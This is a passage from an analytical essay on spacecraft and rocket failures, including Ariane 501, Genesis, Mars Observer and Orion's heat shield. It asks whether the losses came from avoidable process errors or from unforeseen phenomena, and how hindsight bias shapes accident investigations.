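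Part of that software aligned the unit with gravity and true north before launch. It was useless after liftoff but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. The extra running time dated from Ariane 4, where it let a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds resume without a realignment of 45 minutes or more. Ariane 4 had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need it, but the engineers kept it so that both rockets would use common software.

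The alignment program calculated a number that depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer. An integer of that size cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number grew too large to convert. The standby unit shut itself down, and the active unit did the same about a twentieth of a second later. The active unit then sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the force of the air tore the rocket apart.

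The software's designers had considered this sort of error and found seven variables that could overflow in a conversion. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent, reasoning that these variables either had physical limits or were well within the safe range. On Ariane 4, this was true of the variable that later caused the failure. The board found no evidence that anybody had checked the reasoning against trajectory data, and the code did not mention the reasoning, so outside reviewers had little chance of challenging it.

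The standby unit did not help because its designers had planned for random hardware faults. If a component burns out in one unit, the same component in the other is probably still working. But two copies of the same program, given the same input, will produce the same error. The specification required a unit to shut down after any error, even one in a program that no longer served a purpose, so both units shut down although their hardware was working.

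Two kinds of test could have exposed the problem. The supplier could have fed the unit simulated signals from an Ariane 5 flight, but the tests followed the unit's specification, and the project partners had agreed to leave the new trajectory out of it. Simulations of the whole flight, which used much of the real equipment, could also have exposed the problem if they had included the real units. Engineers had planned to include them but decided in 1992 to use software models instead, partly because they considered the units fully qualified by the earlier tests. After the loss, investigators ran the unit's software with the flight's trajectory and reproduced the failure.

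The engineers also left out the units for other reasons, such as the difficulty of generating sufficiently precise test signals. The board accepted these reasons as technically valid but thought a less precise test of the complete system would have been better.

### Genesis: the sensors that faced the wrong way

The Genesis probe collected solar wind particles, and its capsule returned them to Earth in September 2004. Deceleration should have closed small switches that released the capsule's parachute, but the switches never closed, and the capsule hit the Utah desert at 193 miles per hour. Scientists recovered most of the broken collectors and completed most of their experiments.

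The Genesis engineers had copied the circuit from Stardust, a probe that collected comet dust. Stardust's electronics fitted into one box, but Genesis needed more circuit cards, so the engineers split the design between two boxes and turned the cards. The switches work in only one direction, and in the new layout they faced the wrong way.

Genesis's engineers did not run a spin test, which imitates deceleration, although Stardust's engineers had run one. Cheng and Smith, of The Aerospace Corporation, write that the two Genesis boxes were difficult to spin together and that the engineers believed the design had already been proven in flight, so they verified the new assembly by inspection. Inspection was a poor substitute because, as failure analysis specialist Peter Ladkin told Communications of the ACM, many devices look symmetrical but do not work symmetrically.

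Nisley (2006), in *Failure Analysis*, quotes the Genesis investigation board's finding that the design review also missed the error. A "Red Team" of reviewers missed it too, and did not notice that the verification had been inadequate. The board blamed a common belief that heritage designs needed less scrutiny than new ones. Heritage designs are hardware or software that engineers reuse and trust because it worked on an earlier mission.

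The switches were sensitive to direction, and the drawing of the switch clearly showed the required direction, although the board agreed that the Stardust schematic did not indicate this at all. The engineer who laid out the card apparently did not understand the drawing. Cheng and Smith say that nobody knew about the sensitivity, which is too generous to the project. By the knowledge test, this was a process error, because the decisive fact was already in the project's own documents.

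The same kind of mistake has continued to destroy spacecraft. In 2016, Japan's Hitomi space telescope broke up in orbit after an update to its thruster software. A programmer had edited a table by hand, and nobody had told him to make six negative numbers positive. In 2020, a European Vega rocket failed because someone had reversed the wiring that steered the engine nozzle. Cheng told Communications of the ACM that such "sign errors" cause more spacecraft failures than any other mistake, though the article gives no count.

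### WIRE and DSP-19: warnings that came too early

In 1999, the small infrared telescope WIRE lost the solid hydrogen that cooled its instrument because a chip briefly switched on all its outputs when it received power. This fired the explosive devices that held the telescope's cover, and the hydrogen escaped. The explosives needed one signal to arm them and another to fire them, but the same chip controlled both signals, so the two safeguards failed together.

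The designers did not allow for this behaviour, despite NASA's notes on it, but a realistic test of the circuit should have caught the problem. The fault depended on how long the chip had been without power. During testing, engineers switched the equipment on every day, so the fault rarely appeared, whereas before launch the equipment was off for about two weeks. The fault probably appeared once on the ground, when a device that stood in for the explosives triggered as the power came on, but the engineers decided that the device was too sensitive.

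The Titan IV carrying the American missile-warning satellite DSP-19 failed on 9 April 1999 because tightly wrapped tape kept two parts of the upper stage from separating. Cheng and Smith quote the assembly instructions, which told technicians to apply the tape "within 0.5 inches of the mounting bracket flange". The instructions should have required a gap of between half an inch and an inch. The technicians did not know that the parts had to separate, and they thought they should wrap the tape as tightly as possible. An inspector with the same instructions would have approved their work.

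The connector had jammed on every earlier flight, and engineers could have caught this fault by examining the data from those flights. But the flights had succeeded, and nobody acted on the signs. After the loss, The Aerospace Corporation began routinely logging every abnormal reading from a launch and assigning an expert to explain it.

### What a reviewer has to compare

According to Cheng and Smith, such errors survive because engineers can check flight hardware and software only against requirements they know about. If a requirement is missing or wrong, reviewers who compare the product with the documents will find nothing wrong, however many times they check. Ariane's inertial units did what their specification required, including shutting down. Polar Lander's programmers had no written requirement to ignore the signal from an unfolding leg. The technicians who wrapped the tape on DSP-19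 followed their instructions.

But this explanation does not fit Mars Climate Orbiter. Its interface specification was correct, and the file plainly violated it. In the Milstar loss, the correct constant was also available on paper. An ordinary comparison, done properly, could have saved either mission.

The remedy therefore depends on the kind of omission. If a correct requirement exists, someone has to make sure the real product is compared with it, but if the requirement is missing, someone has to ask what the document leaves out. The Ariane board recommended including people from outside the project in reviews and having reviewers examine the substance of the team's arguments instead of checking that the team has carried out its verifications. It also recommended including trajectory data in the specifications.

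Cheng and Smith describe another approach, a list of 100 questions for reviewers that their colleagues drew from past failures. One question is whether the analyst has inspected the actual hardware. It comes from a satellite that failed because the thermal model of its solar array left out wiring that trapped heat. Looking at the array would have revealed the omission. Questions like this let reviewers look beyond the project's documents, but a list drawn from past failures is most useful for catching mistakes that have been made before.

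Thomas Young, who led a review of NASA's Mars programme after the losses of 1999, said that "experienced oversight, sufficient testing, and independent analysis" can prevent mistakes, according to SpaceNews. The loss of Polar Lander suggests that independence alone is not enough. The 50 experts were experienced, many came from outside the project, and they asked the right question, but they depended on the developer for the answer.

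### Heritage and "test as you fly"

Heritage helps explain why capable engineers skipped checks they would probably have run on a new design. A successful flight is good evidence that a design works, but only under the conditions of that flight. Ariane 4 could never gain horizontal speed fast enough to cause the overflow, so its successful flights did not test what would happen on a faster rocket. The Stardust circuit had worked with its switches facing one way. The Mars Climate Orbiter navigators expected their spacecraft to behave like Mars Global Surveyor, so they did not find out enough about how it differed.

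Reusing designs was reasonable. The Ariane board supposed that engineers had kept the alignment feature because they thought it unwise to change software that worked, and such changes can introduce new errors. Polar Lander's managers told their team to use existing designs wherever possible, and JPL's board considered this policy sound on the whole. The problem was that engineers reused designs without listing the conditions they depended on. The Ariane board proposed that every mission-critical device come with a statement of its limits, which would have shown that the inertial unit did not suit the new trajectory.

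Leveson gives a broader explanation, complacency, which she calls the root cause of most of the other factors in the five accidents she studied, including Ariane 501 and both Mars losses. At JPL, for example, 30 years of successful navigation had led people to regard orbiting Mars as routine. Complacency explains Ariane 501 less well, because the designers examined every operation that could overflow. They missed the error because they assumed the flight path of Ariane 4 rather than Ariane 5.

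"Test as you fly" is the rule that tests should reproduce the configuration and conditions of the real mission. Ground tests missed so many errors because they broke this rule. WIRE's circuit was never off for long enough in testing to reveal its fault, and nobody tested Genesis's switches under deceleration or Ariane's unit along its new flight path. Skipper, a joint American and Russian satellite, lost power in 1995 because its solar array was wired backwards. Its engineers had measured the amount of current in ground tests but not its direction.

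Engineers cannot follow the rule completely. No test bench can reproduce a rocket's acceleration along all three axes, so even a good test of Ariane's unit would have needed artificial signals. Every test differs from the flight in some way, and engineers have to judge which differences matter. They may base that judgement on the same mistaken assumption that caused the error. Genesis's engineers believed that the new layout made no difference, so a spin test would have seemed to them like an expensive repeat of Stardust's.

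Managers sometimes skip a test knowing the risk. Polar Lander carried two small probes, together called Deep Space 2, that were meant to strike the Martian surface at about 200 metres per second and keep working. The project cancelled an impact test of a complete probe at that speed. Managers at JPL and NASA reviewed the risk and accepted it to save time and money, whereas the Ariane partners apparently did not see the danger of omitting the rocket's trajectory. Neither probe ever made contact. The board found four plausible explanations but could not identify a probable cause, so nobody knows whether the test would have prevented the loss.

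### Shortages of money and people

Tight budgets weakened several of these checks. NASA developed and launched the two Mars spacecraft of 1998 and 1999 for about what it had spent on one earlier lander, Mars Pathfinder. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions* reports that the outside panel reviewing the Mars programme estimated that the two failed missions were underfunded by about 30 percent. Much of Lockheed Martin's development staff worked 60 hours a week for long periods, and a few people worked 80. In many important technical areas, one person did the work without a colleague who knew enough to question it. JPL's board called colleagues working together "the first and best line of defense against errors". Genesis also had little spare time or money, and its board complained that technical reviews had become superficial.

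Ariane 5 is the best evidence that a simple mistake can pass reviews and tests without a shortage of money or staff. Its inquiry board did not blame a shortage of either. The board praised the programme's engineering and the completeness of its documents, and noted that reviewers on a project of that size deal with thousands of potential failures. The partners had discussed including the Ariane 5 trajectory in the inertial unit's specification and agreed to leave it out.

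## Which missions were lost to something nobody knew?

In the mid-2000s, Wayne Eleazer built a database of launch failures for the US Air Force and came to believe that competent engineers had already found every way a rocket could fail. He writes in The Space Review's *Launch failures* that since at least 1987 they had only found new ways to repeat old failures. Over the next ten years he changed his mind, as rockets began to fail for reasons he had never recorded.

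An Atlas-Centaur rocket failed in 1987 after it triggered a lightning strike during its ascent and the surge changed a single word in the guidance computer's program. Even this failure was not entirely new, since lightning had also struck Apollo 12 in 1969, though that mission survived.

Eleazer's database starts in 1975, covers only launchers, and groups causes into broad "failure modes", so he filed the lightning strike under guidance and navigation along with ordinary computer faults. He counts a failure as new if he had nothing like it on file. But Prokop classes two failures from Eleazer's 20 quiet years as unknown-unknowns, the Pegasus XL of 1994 and the Delta III of 1998. Both rockets lost control, as many had before, but for reasons their engineers did not understand.

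Two of his older examples show that a failure can look like a surprise even when people already knew of the danger. In 1980, fuel leaked into the gearcase of an Atlas engine carrying the weather satellite NOAA-B. The engine lost about 20 percent of its performance, which helped ruin the mission. Some engineers said afterwards that they had seen this happen on test stands but had not bothered to tell anyone. At about the same time, the industry discovered that solder it had used for decades in contact with liquid oxygen could explode if jolted. Replacing the solder would have cost too much and delayed launches, so the industry accepted the hazard.

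### Brittle propellant and a tumbling satellite

In the early 1940s, engineers at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) built solid-fuel motors to help aircraft take off. The motors usually worked within a day of casting but tended to explode after two days or more. The plasticizer, which kept the propellant flexible, was evaporating, leaving the propellant so brittle that it broke up at ignition. Solid propellant burns on its exposed surfaces, so the broken pieces produced gas much faster than an intact block, and the pressure burst the case. As a temporary fix, the engineers cast the motors in the small hours and took them straight to the airfield. Some still exploded, but few enough for the tests to continue.

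Nobody in the tiny rocket industry of the time seems to have known about this. Chemists probably knew that plastics can turn brittle as they lose plasticizer, so the decisive fact may have been known to science.

Explorer 1, America's first satellite, discovered a belt of charged particles around Earth in 1958. It was a tube about two metres long and 16 centimetres across, designed to spin around its long axis like a rifle bullet, but soon after launch it was turning end over end.

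A spinning body's angular momentum, *L*, stays the same unless something outside exerts a twisting force on it. Its energy of rotation is *E* = *L*²/2*I*, where *I* is the moment of inertia, a measure of how far its mass lies from the axis of spin. Explorer 1's flexible wire antennas bent as it wobbled, turning some of this energy into heat. A perfectly rigid satellite would have lost no energy and could have kept spinning around its long axis. Since *L* could not change, *E* could fall only if *I* rose, and *I* is largest when a long tube turns end over end. For a uniform tube of Explorer 1's proportions, *I* is then about a hundred times as large as it is around the long axis, so the satellite could lose about 99 percent of its rotational energy while keeping the same angular momentum.

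*Mishaps in Space* (David, 2005) calls Explorer 1 a classic case of an unstable design and says some of its problems came from construction errors. The designers had built a flexible satellite, but the textbook rule for stable spin applied to rigid bodies. Existing physics was enough to predict the tumbling, though hardly anyone had experience building satellites.

### The valve that leaked hydrogen

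On 15 June 2007, the second stage of an Atlas V ran out of fuel before it reached the planned speed. Its RL10 engine had made an unusually long burn, after which a propellant valve leaked hydrogen into space. According to Eleazer, nobody knew that a long burn could make the valve leak.

Engineers had tested the valve with nitrogen, which is safer to handle than hydrogen. Eleazer says only that nitrogen was not similar enough to reveal the problem, but two differences are obvious. Liquid nitrogen boils at −196 °C and liquid hydrogen at −253 °C, so nitrogen cannot chill a valve as much, and metal parts and seals shrink by different amounts as they cool. Hydrogen is also much lighter and escapes faster through a small gap.

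This failure is one of the better candidates for an unforeseen phenomenon, but the testing weakens the case. The engineers knew they had tested with a substitute for hydrogen, and a long run with real hydrogen might have revealed the leak. Whether skipping that run was a process error depends on whether they had any reason to think the difference mattered, and Eleazer does not say if they did.

### Carbon fibre in liquid oxygen

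On 1 September 2016, a SpaceX Falcon 9 exploded on its launch pad while a ground crew was filling its tanks for a test. The liquid oxygen tank contained a smaller tank of helium, wrapped in carbon fibre for strength. SpaceX put it there because cold helium takes up less room, so the tank could hold more.

Oxygen became trapped in the carbon-fibre wrapping. Liquid oxygen freezes only about 36 °C below its boiling point, so very cold helium flowing into the tank could freeze it. That left solid oxygen pressed against carbon, which burns, and the mixture needs very little energy to explode. Eleazer thought people might never be certain what set it off.

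The general danger was already known. In the late 1940s, engineers on the X-1 rocket plane learned from an explosion that a leather gasket was incompatible with liquid oxygen. Older Atlas rockets also chilled their helium, but they kept the helium tank outside the oxygen tank, in a jacket of liquid nitrogen. SpaceX apparently did not know that oxygen could lodge in the wrapping around its helium tanks and freeze there, so the loss only partly counts as one caused by something nobody knew.

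It is hard to be sure that nobody else knew. After one of these fibre-wrapped tanks failed in a laboratory at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, the centre commissioned a study of how such tanks fail. Most private companies refused to take part because they feared the study would make their products look bad. Some smaller firms agreed to share their failure data but then said they had none.

Cheng and Smith of The Aerospace Corporation give a grimmer example of the same reluctance. In 1993, a meter for checking a solid rocket motor's firing circuit was missing a part that limited its voltage. The meter ignited the motor and killed a technician. Only after this became public did two other facilities reveal that the same meter had set off their rockets. An investigator who asked around before then could easily have concluded that nobody knew of the danger.

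### The valve that exploded

The Earth-observation satellite Landsat 6 failed in October 1993 when a pyrotechnic valve exploded. This type of single-use valve keeps a line sealed until a small explosive charge opens it. It is light and reliable, but it puts the charge close to the propellant. Hydrazine, a common satellite fuel, can decompose explosively if hot gas or sudden compression heats it.

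Cheng and Smith do not say what their "unpredictable mechanism" was. If they are right, Landsat 6 was lost to something nobody knew. But the claim rests on one line in a table, and "unpredictable" could describe a new effect or a familiar one that occurs at random.

Other evidence from the same year suggests that engineers were still learning how these valves could fail. In tests by British Aerospace, some European valves shot out the initiator, the plug that sets off the charge, at about 200 metres per second. Firing the valve had worn away the screw threads that held it in place. American engineers then examined similar valves from the test batch for another spacecraft, Mars Observer, and found that about half of the thread was gone, although no initiator had come out.

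### Mars Observer

NASA lost contact with Mars Observer on 21 August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Writers on AI alignment have used the loss as an example. Cheng and Smith classify it as both an engineering mistake and a technology surprise, one of nine entries in their list that fall into both categories. Both classifications depend on a cause that nobody has proved.

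The main engines mixed a fuel, monomethyl hydrazine, with nitrogen tetroxide, an oxidizer that ignites it on contact. Before the engines could fire, high-pressure helium had to flow through shared pipes into both propellant tanks. Check valves, which are supposed to let fluid through in only one direction, kept the oxidizer from creeping back up the pipes.

The Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board (1993) thought that a little oxidizer had probably seeped back through the check valves anyway during the 11-month flight and condensed in the cold pipes beyond. On 21 August, the spacecraft fired the pyrotechnic valves that released the helium. The helium swept the oxidizer into the fuel line, where the mixture ignited and burst the titanium pipe. The escaping gas then set the spacecraft spinning at perhaps 30 to 50 degrees a second, too fast to keep its antenna pointed at Earth or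 its solar panels at the Sun. Fuel may also have sprayed over its electronics.

The board asked three laboratories to test parts of this account. JPL exposed check valves like the spacecraft's to oxidizer for up to two weeks. Extrapolating from those tests, the board estimated that one or two grams could have leaked through during the flight, even if every valve worked normally. It calculated that just 20 milligrams, burning with fuel, could heat a centimetre of the pipe by 500 °C, and titanium that hot has lost nearly all its strength.

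The Naval Research Laboratory then simulated the reaction. With two grams of oxidizer, the pressure peaked at 30,000 to 70,000 pounds per square inch, depending on how much fuel was in the line, and the pipe would have burst in well under a millisecond. But the simulation assumed the worst case, in which the liquids mixed completely. When an Air Force laboratory mixed them in similar pipework, most of the tests produced no pressure pulse at all. In one test with four grams, sensors recorded up to 4,500 pounds per square inch, and bulges in the steel suggested about 11,000 elsewhere. The leak could therefore have destroyed the spacecraft, but these results don't prove that it did.

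#### Why nobody could prove the cause

Mars Observer had switched off its transmitter before it released the helium. Engineers feared that the shock of the pyrotechnic valves would damage the transmitter's amplifier tubes, and they had never tested the tubes for that shock. They planned for ten minutes of silence and about four more for the tubes to warm up, but the signal never came back. Investigators had no data from the failure and no wreckage. The board's chairman, Timothy Coffey, told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that this made it "impossible" to provide conclusive evidence.

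The board listed about 60 possible failures and eliminated most of them. It ruled out random faults because one was unlikely to occur in that particular quarter of an hour after 11 months of nearly trouble-free flight. It also ruled out failures that would have left a detectable signal. For example, the loss of the spacecraft's main clock could explain the early silence, but simulations showed that about an hour and a half later the antenna would have pointed close enough to Earth for a signal to be detected.

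Three explanations remained besides the leak. A pressure regulator could have stuck open and burst a tank, a pyrotechnic valve could have shot its initiator into the fuel tank, or the power supply could have short-circuited. The short circuit became more plausible when engineers opened the spare power supply and found three of its ten large diodes misaligned and touching the metal case or nearly touching it.

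JPL held its own inquiry. JPL's *Potential Causes of the Loss of Mars Observer Identified* gives three ways a breach in the propulsion system could have happened. According to Malin Space Science Systems' *The Loss of Mars Observer* (1995), JPL's investigators also considered two causes that were not on the other board's final list: a fault that disabled both computers and the loss of both transmitters.

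Elimination works only if the list of possible causes is complete, and the board had reason to doubt that it was. In its last days, the board learned that the first stage of the launch rocket had run out of fuel in flight and might have jolted the spacecraft. A pipe cracked at that moment would have gone unnoticed until the helium reached it 11 months later. The board had no time to look into this.

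In September 1993, controllers made a last attempt to find out whether the spacecraft was intact. They told it to switch on a separate radio beacon, and radio astronomers in the United States and Britain listened for the signal. Nobody realized that the beacon could not work in "safe mode", which controllers had already ordered the spacecraft to enter.

#### Mistake or surprise?

The original plan was to pressurize Mars Observer's tanks five days after launch. In February 1992, seven months before launch, someone reminded the team that the Viking missions to Mars had suffered leaks after pressurizing early, so managers postponed pressurization until the spacecraft reached Mars. *Change in Mars Observer's Flight Plan May Have Caused Its Demise* (Los Angeles Times, 1994) reports that the check valves, which their designers had expected to work for five days, then had to hold for 11 months in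 the cold. The project manager, Glenn Cunningham, conceded that the team had probably not analysed the new conditions enough.

The board left this decision out of its summary, and Coffey called the omission "an oversight", according to AIP's *Final Report Issued on Mars Observer Loss* (1994). But the board criticized the project for relying on valves that had flown only in the relative warmth of Earth orbit. NASA's *Galileo Retro Propulsion Module (RPM) Flow Decay Problem* (1993) says that, to save money, Mars Observer had followed design practices more common in Earth satellites than in planetary missions, which suggests that engineers elsewhere already had better practices.

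The designers also knew that propellant vapours could move through the pipes. They had installed two extra valves to keep fuel and oxidizer vapours apart during the flight, because salts formed when the two reacted had made check valves stick on other spacecraft. The extra valves protected the fuel side, but they did not stop oxidizer from collecting in the pipe on the other side, where the helium could sweep it through.

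Only the amount of oxidizer that got through seems to have been new. The board called the leakage in JPL's tests "rather surprising". Still, JPL discovered it in just a couple of weeks with standard valves. If the leak did destroy Mars Observer, I would be inclined to call the loss a process error, except that Cheng and Smith had a different cause in mind.

According to one account, a corroded joint jammed the pressure regulator, which nobody had qualified for a long mission. The board had also considered a jammed regulator, but suspected that frozen oxidizer or dirt had caused it.

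Osborne (2019) reproduces an informal mailing-list exchange that also mentions the corrosion theory. One participant writes that engineers later recreated the regulator failure in a laboratory, and that people had known for decades that vapour could seep past check valves. Another recalls testing, after a different accident, whether vapour could migrate and condense in the wrong place, and finding this quite difficult to produce. These are recollections rather than evidence, and even if people had known about the seepage for decades by 2019, they may not have known before 1992.

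The corrosion theory helps explain why the loss was marked as a surprise, since the damage would have built up slowly and out of sight. But a ground test that exposed a regulator to oxidizer for several months would probably have revealed it. If a misaligned diode short-circuited the power supply instead, the loss came from a workmanship error and involved no surprise.

### Orion's heat shield

In the most recent case, NASA sent its Orion capsule around the Moon without a crew on the Artemis I mission in late 2022. The capsule landed safely, but its heat shield had shed charred material in a way engineers had not expected.

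The shield is made of Avcoat, which protects the capsule by charring and slowly wearing away. Gas forms inside the Avcoat as it heats up and should escape through the char. Fox Weather's *Artemis II's safe return hinges on its heat shield* reports NASA's finding that the gas could not escape properly. Pressure built up until the material cracked and pieces of char came off.

Much of the trouble came from Orion's "skip entry", in which a capsule dips into the atmosphere, rises again and then makes its final descent. Between the dips, heating decreased, so porous char formed more slowly, but the hot material underneath kept producing gas. Ground tests before the flight had used more intense heating, which formed enough porous char to let the gas out.

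The evidence for this explanation is much better than anything the Mars Observer investigators had. NASA had fitted the shield with pressure sensors, strain gauges and thermometers, and its engineers removed about 200 samples of Avcoat after the flight. National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* also describes a natural comparison within the shield, where the more permeable parts did not lose char in the same way as the less permeable parts.

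Engineers knew that Avcoat produced gas, but apparently not that gentler heating could damage it more. The char loss is therefore a good example of unforeseen behaviour, although a test that matched the skip more closely might have revealed it. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024) also describes unexpected melting and erosion, on the same flight, in the bolts that joined the capsule to its service module.

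For Artemis II, which carried four astronauts, NASA kept the same type of shield and changed the re-entry path. The capsule returned on 10 April 2026. According to Gizmodo's *So How Did Artemis 2's Heat Shield Hold Up?*, NASA's initial review found "no unusual conditions". NASA (2026) described the char loss as minimal and planned more detailed inspections. The result fits NASA's explanation, but one flight on a path that was gentler on the shield cannot show how the shield would have held up on a second long skip.

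### A new failure mode without new physics

In December 2010, a Russian Proton rocket failed to reach orbit although all its systems apparently worked. It carried a new version of its upper stage with larger propellant tanks. The launch crew filled the tanks to the top instead of loading only what the mission needed, which made the stage much too heavy. The rocket might still have reached orbit on a steeper path designed to use the extra propellant, but its guidance program was written for a lighter vehicle.

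Eleazer had no category for this failure, so he created one, "Incorrect Mass Properties". He thought one earlier Japanese failure might also belong there, but otherwise the Proton failure was the first of its kind. By the knowledge test, it was still an ordinary process error, because preventing it required no new discovery. Engineers already knew that a heavier rocket accelerates more slowly, and the people who designed the larger tanks knew their capacity.

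The Falcon 9 failure of June 2015 was also new only in a limited way. A strut broke inside the second stage and released a high-pressure tank, which wrecked the stage. Every other structural failure Eleazer had recorded since 1975 involved a fairing, the shell that protects the payload. But engineers already knew that a strut could break under load.

### Where surprises turn up

The Atlas V valve is the strongest case of a mission harmed by something nobody knew, at least on Eleazer's account. Landsat 6 may be another, if its failure mechanism was unknown. The 2016 Falcon 9 explosion qualifies only if one treats the trapping of the oxygen as the decisive fact, rather than the danger of putting carbon in liquid oxygen. Orion's char loss was also unforeseen, but it does not strictly qualify, because an unforeseen phenomenon has to contribute to a loss and NASA recovered the capsule.

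Most of these surprises followed a change. Eleazer links the new failures to a new period of innovation in rocket design. Three of Prokop's four unknown-unknowns in spaceflight occurred on a vehicle's maiden flight, and the fourth occurred on the Gemini capsule's first flight with a crew. The first Delta IV Heavy had a similar problem in 2004, when bubbles in the propellant flow caused its sensors to falsely indicate an empty tank and the first stage shut down early.

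Established hardware can fail this way too. The RL10 engine had been flying since the 1960s when the Atlas V burned it for unusually long, and Falcon 9 had been flying for six years. Mars Observer's valves were standard parts in an unfamiliar environment. New conditions seem to be what matters, and a new rocket brings many of them at once.

Few Mars missions are clear examples. *Mars Missions Failure Report Assortment Review and Conspectus* (Biswal and Annavarapu, 2019) lists two possible ones. The Soviet Mars 3 lander stopped transmitting about 20 seconds after touchdown in 1971. The cause is unknown but may have been a dust storm. In 2016, Europe's Schiaparelli lander moved unexpectedly during its descent, beyond what its motion sensor could measure. Its software then calculated that it was below ground, and it crashed. The motion may have been unforeseen, but investigators also faulted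 the design for not coping with an overloaded sensor.

Nobody has counted how many new designs flew without any surprise, so the size of the extra risk is unknown. New designs also seem to lead to more ordinary mistakes, as Schultz's list suggested, so knowing that a failed rocket was new does little to show whether its engineers made a mistake or encountered something nobody knew about.

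## Does hindsight make failures look more preventable than they were?

Nearly everyone who has classified space failures knew how each mission ended. Investigators also know which of thousands of checks turned out to matter, and their job is to recommend changes. This could make an unforeseen phenomenon look like a process error, or make an error look much easier to catch than it was.

### An organizational cause by definition

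NASA's definition requires a root cause to be an organizational factor, so a NASA board that follows the procedure will always report an organizational cause. The number of such reports therefore doesn't prove that organizations cause most failures. Williams and colleagues found that faulty human interactions were the main root causes in their fifty-odd cases, but they started from NASA's definition. Two of them, with more than 30 years on launch programmes, chose the root causes by their own judgement.

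They tested their results by turning the human causes into scores and using the scores to predict how often a Titan IV with a Centaur upper stage would fail. The prediction was 4.46 percent and the actual figure was 6.67 percent, which they call reasonable agreement. But one failure in fifteen flights would give 6.67 percent, and a sample that small is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from a fraction of 1 percent to about 30 percent.

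Wayne Eleazer, who built the Air Force's failure database, discusses the same difficulty in another article for The Space Review. He writes that blaming management for every launch failure is tempting and in one sense correct, but he declines to do so because rockets also fail under prudent managers. Blaming management every time also wouldn't help distinguish one failure from another.

The case for process errors doesn't depend on NASA's definition of a root cause, though. Neither Cheng and Smith's tally nor Prokop's required a failure to have an organizational root cause. The drawing of the Genesis switch showed which way it had to face, regardless of what the board called the root cause.

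### What knowing the outcome does to judgement

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured it in 1975. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, describes three experiments with students in Israel.

In the first experiment, each student read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One passage described the start of Britain's war with the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. One group read only the passage. The other four groups also read a sentence saying which outcome had occurred. Each was given a different outcome, so three of the four received false information.

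Students who didn't know the outcome gave the British a 33.8 percent chance of winning and the Gurkhas 21.3 percent. Those who read that the British had won gave the British 57.2 percent, and those who read that the Gurkhas had won gave the Gurkhas 38.4 percent. Fischhoff ran the experiment six times with four different events, and in all 24 comparisons students rated an outcome as more likely if they believed it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Students who read that an outcome had happened gave it roughly double the odds.

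Students also rated how much each fact in the passage had mattered, on a scale of one to seven. The fact that British officers had learned caution only after "sharp reverses" scored 5.78 among students who believed the British had won and 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had. This result may matter more to an investigation board than the shift in probability, because a board has to decide which of many memos and odd readings should have caught somebody's attention.

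The second experiment tested whether people could set the outcome aside. Eighty students read the same passages with an outcome and answered as they thought they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average. In the third, 94 students guessed how other students, who hadn't known the outcome, had answered. Those who had read an outcome guessed 8.7 points too high for it. A board has much the same task when it works out how a danger looked to engineers before the launch.

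Fischhoff also describes a study of real predictions. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Mao. Weeks or months later, for events they believed had happened, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had.

Later evidence is more mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication and two failed ones. The successful replication, in 2021, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a medium-sized effect. The failed replications, in 2024 and 2025, also examined symptoms of depression.

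Some people can correct for the bias when asked. In an experiment reported in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who knew an outcome first gave it a probability of 58.85 percent. When then asked to judge the outcome as if they didn't know it, they lowered the probability to 49.22 percent, a correction about as large as the usual bias. They may have guessed that the second answer was supposed to be lower.

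In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people rated outcomes as 12.6 points less foreseeable after learning them, yet remembered their earlier expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been. So hindsight doesn't always make an event look more foreseeable, even when it distorts people's memories.

Prokop's tally is the easiest to check for how much hindsight could change the results. She judged nine of her 55 software incidents (16 percent) unknowable and thought the programmers could have anticipated the situations involved in another 13. If she misjudged about half of those 13 because of hindsight, the unknowable share would rise to about 28 percent. If she misjudged all of them, it would rise to 40 percent. Most of the remaining incidents came from things like wrong data, wrong commands and programming slips, where it is harder to argue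 that nobody could have known.

Written records also give some protection against hindsight bias. The memo with the correct Milstar constant existed before the launch, so the investigators' bias could not have created it. But a record proves only that somebody knew a fact, not that a busy engineer could have picked it out from everything else on file. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote of Pearl Harbor that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event. According to Eleazer, close-out photographs of DSP-19's upper stage "clearly showed" the badly wrapped tape, but the technicians and inspectors had no reason to think that tight tape was a fault.

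Retelling a failure can also make it look simpler. Eleazer writes that simulations before the Milstar launch revealed problems, which managers ignored because of the schedule. In Leveson's longer account, staff did try to follow up the odd readings, and the engineers in Denver settled on an explanation that was true but incomplete. The failure was still a process error, but anyone who has read only the short version will think it was much easier to prevent than it was.

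### Stopping at something fixable

As Leveson noted, investigators have to stop somewhere, often at a cause with a known cure. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, called this a "pragmatic stop-rule" and argued in *Event analysis and the problem of causality* that the causes people identify after an accident depend on this rule.

*What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg et al., 2009) examined eight manuals for accident investigators. All eight relied on what the researchers call complex linear models, in which several causes combine but still lead step by step to the accident. The manuals mostly directed investigators towards people, technology, organization and information. Lundberg and colleagues concluded that investigators find the sorts of cause their model assumes, and that these causes then become the things to fix. *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*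 (Cedergren and Petersen, 2011) adds that investigators often adopt these assumptions without noticing, from their own understanding of accidents or from their method.

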